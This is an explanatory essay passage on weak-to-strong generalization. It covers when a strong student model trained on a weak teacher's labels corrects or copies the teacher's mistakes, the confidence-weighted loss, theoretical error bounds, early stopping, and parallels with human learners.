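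(1 − α) × (log loss on the teacher's label) + α × (log loss on its own best guess),

where α sets how much weight its own guess gets. They raised α gradually at the start of training, so that the student could first learn the task from the teacher.

Suppose the student classifies a husky in snow as a dog and Alice labels it 0. For that picture alone, the formula's value is lowest when the student gives "dog" a probability of α. The student therefore switches to Alice's label if α is 0.25 and keeps its own answer if α is 0.75. On the language tasks, with the largest student and the smallest teacher, the confidence term raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent.

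The term reinforces the student's guess even when the teacher's label is right. If Alice correctly labels a Komondor and the student mistakes it for a mop, the same α of 0.75 helps preserve the student's mistake. The method works when the student's first guesses are better than the teacher's labels where the two disagree, which depends on what the student learned earlier.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained simple classifiers on a large model's internal features, using labels with different kinds of errors. When the errors were random, the classifiers recovered almost all of the gap. They recovered much less when the labels came from a teacher that used some of the same features, so that they could reproduce its errors exactly. A mixture of the two kinds of errors gave results in between.

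The researchers acknowledge that their main experiments may be too favourable for this reason. A small model's mistakes may be hard for a large model to predict, but future systems will have learned from huge amounts of human writing and should be very good at predicting what people will say. They may therefore imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. The large models had also probably been trained on people's correct solutions to similar tasks, but people cannot write such solutions for tasks that are beyond them.

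### When a student cannot fit the mistakes

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) argues that a student will correct its teacher when the student cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors.

Suppose Alice mislabels one poodle in twenty by pressing the wrong key, and the student tends to give similar pictures the same label. To copy one of these slips, the student would have to mislabel many similar poodles that Alice got right, so it does better to ignore the slip. But Alice also mislabels huskies in snow, and those pictures look most like each other, so the student can copy that mistake without getting anything else wrong.

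For students that predict numbers, researchers can state the gain exactly. Suppose that

- some function available to the student gives all the correct answers,
- any average of two functions available to the student is also available to it,
- the student chooses the available function closest to the teacher's answers.

With distance measured by average squared difference, a standard fact of geometry then gives

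student's error ≤ teacher's error − (disagreement between student and teacher).

If the teacher's average squared error is 0.05 and the student's answers differ from the teacher's by 0.03, the student's error is at most 0.02. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a similar result for students that output probabilities, again under certain assumptions.

The student improves on the teacher only if it cannot fully match the teacher's answers. If one of its available functions reproduces all those answers, mistakes included, the student will choose that function, the disagreement will be zero, and the theory will guarantee no improvement. Solomonoff induction is the extreme case, because its hypotheses include every computable labeller. The theory therefore favours students that are limited, at least in their ability to reproduce their teachers' mistakes.

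The 2025 paper also studies classification, where the student chooses among categories. It finds that the main limits are the quality of the teacher and the objective the student optimises. The teacher must generalise well, and its confidence must match its accuracy. The student must not train for too long, or it will start to fit the teacher's errors. Experiments with language models and smaller neural networks supported these conclusions.

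The OpenAI researchers had seen the same thing in 2023. On some tasks with a large gap between teacher and student, the student's accuracy against the correct answers rose at first and then fell, even before the student had seen every label once.

### Patterns, prior knowledge and length of training

The chess models and Simon show how much a learner can achieve when errors are scattered. The models started with no knowledge of chess and Simon with none of ASL, and both needed only to favour what they saw most often. This habit failed when the errors had a pattern, as with the vehicle handshape, a trap that most players fall into, or a popular misconception. The experiments with made-up languages separate scattered errors from patterned ones most clearly, because the rare determiners appeared equally often in both versions and adults dropped them only when they were unpredictable.

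In these cases, only prior knowledge helped against systematic errors. GPT-4 could overrule a weak teacher because it had already learned a great deal about the tasks, and newer models can reject misconceptions partly because their training text also contains the corrections. But prior knowledge has to be right about the specific point the teacher gets wrong. The learner also has to use that knowledge, which did not reliably happen in the tests by Canavan and colleagues.

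Further training gives a learner more reason to adopt its teachers' errors when those errors follow a pattern, but not when they are unpredictable. After seven years of his parents' signing, Simon still did not reproduce their unpredictable errors, because there was no pattern for him to find. The 2025 results agree with the calculation for Solomonoff induction on this point, although a neural network works differently, adjusting its weights gradually rather than comparing the lengths of programs.

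Stopping early can therefore help, but someone has to decide when. As with the length penalty, held-back labels from the same teacher are a poor guide. Expert-checked answers help only if they include some of the cases the teacher gets wrong. In Alice's lesson, at least a few of the checked pictures would have to show huskies in snow.
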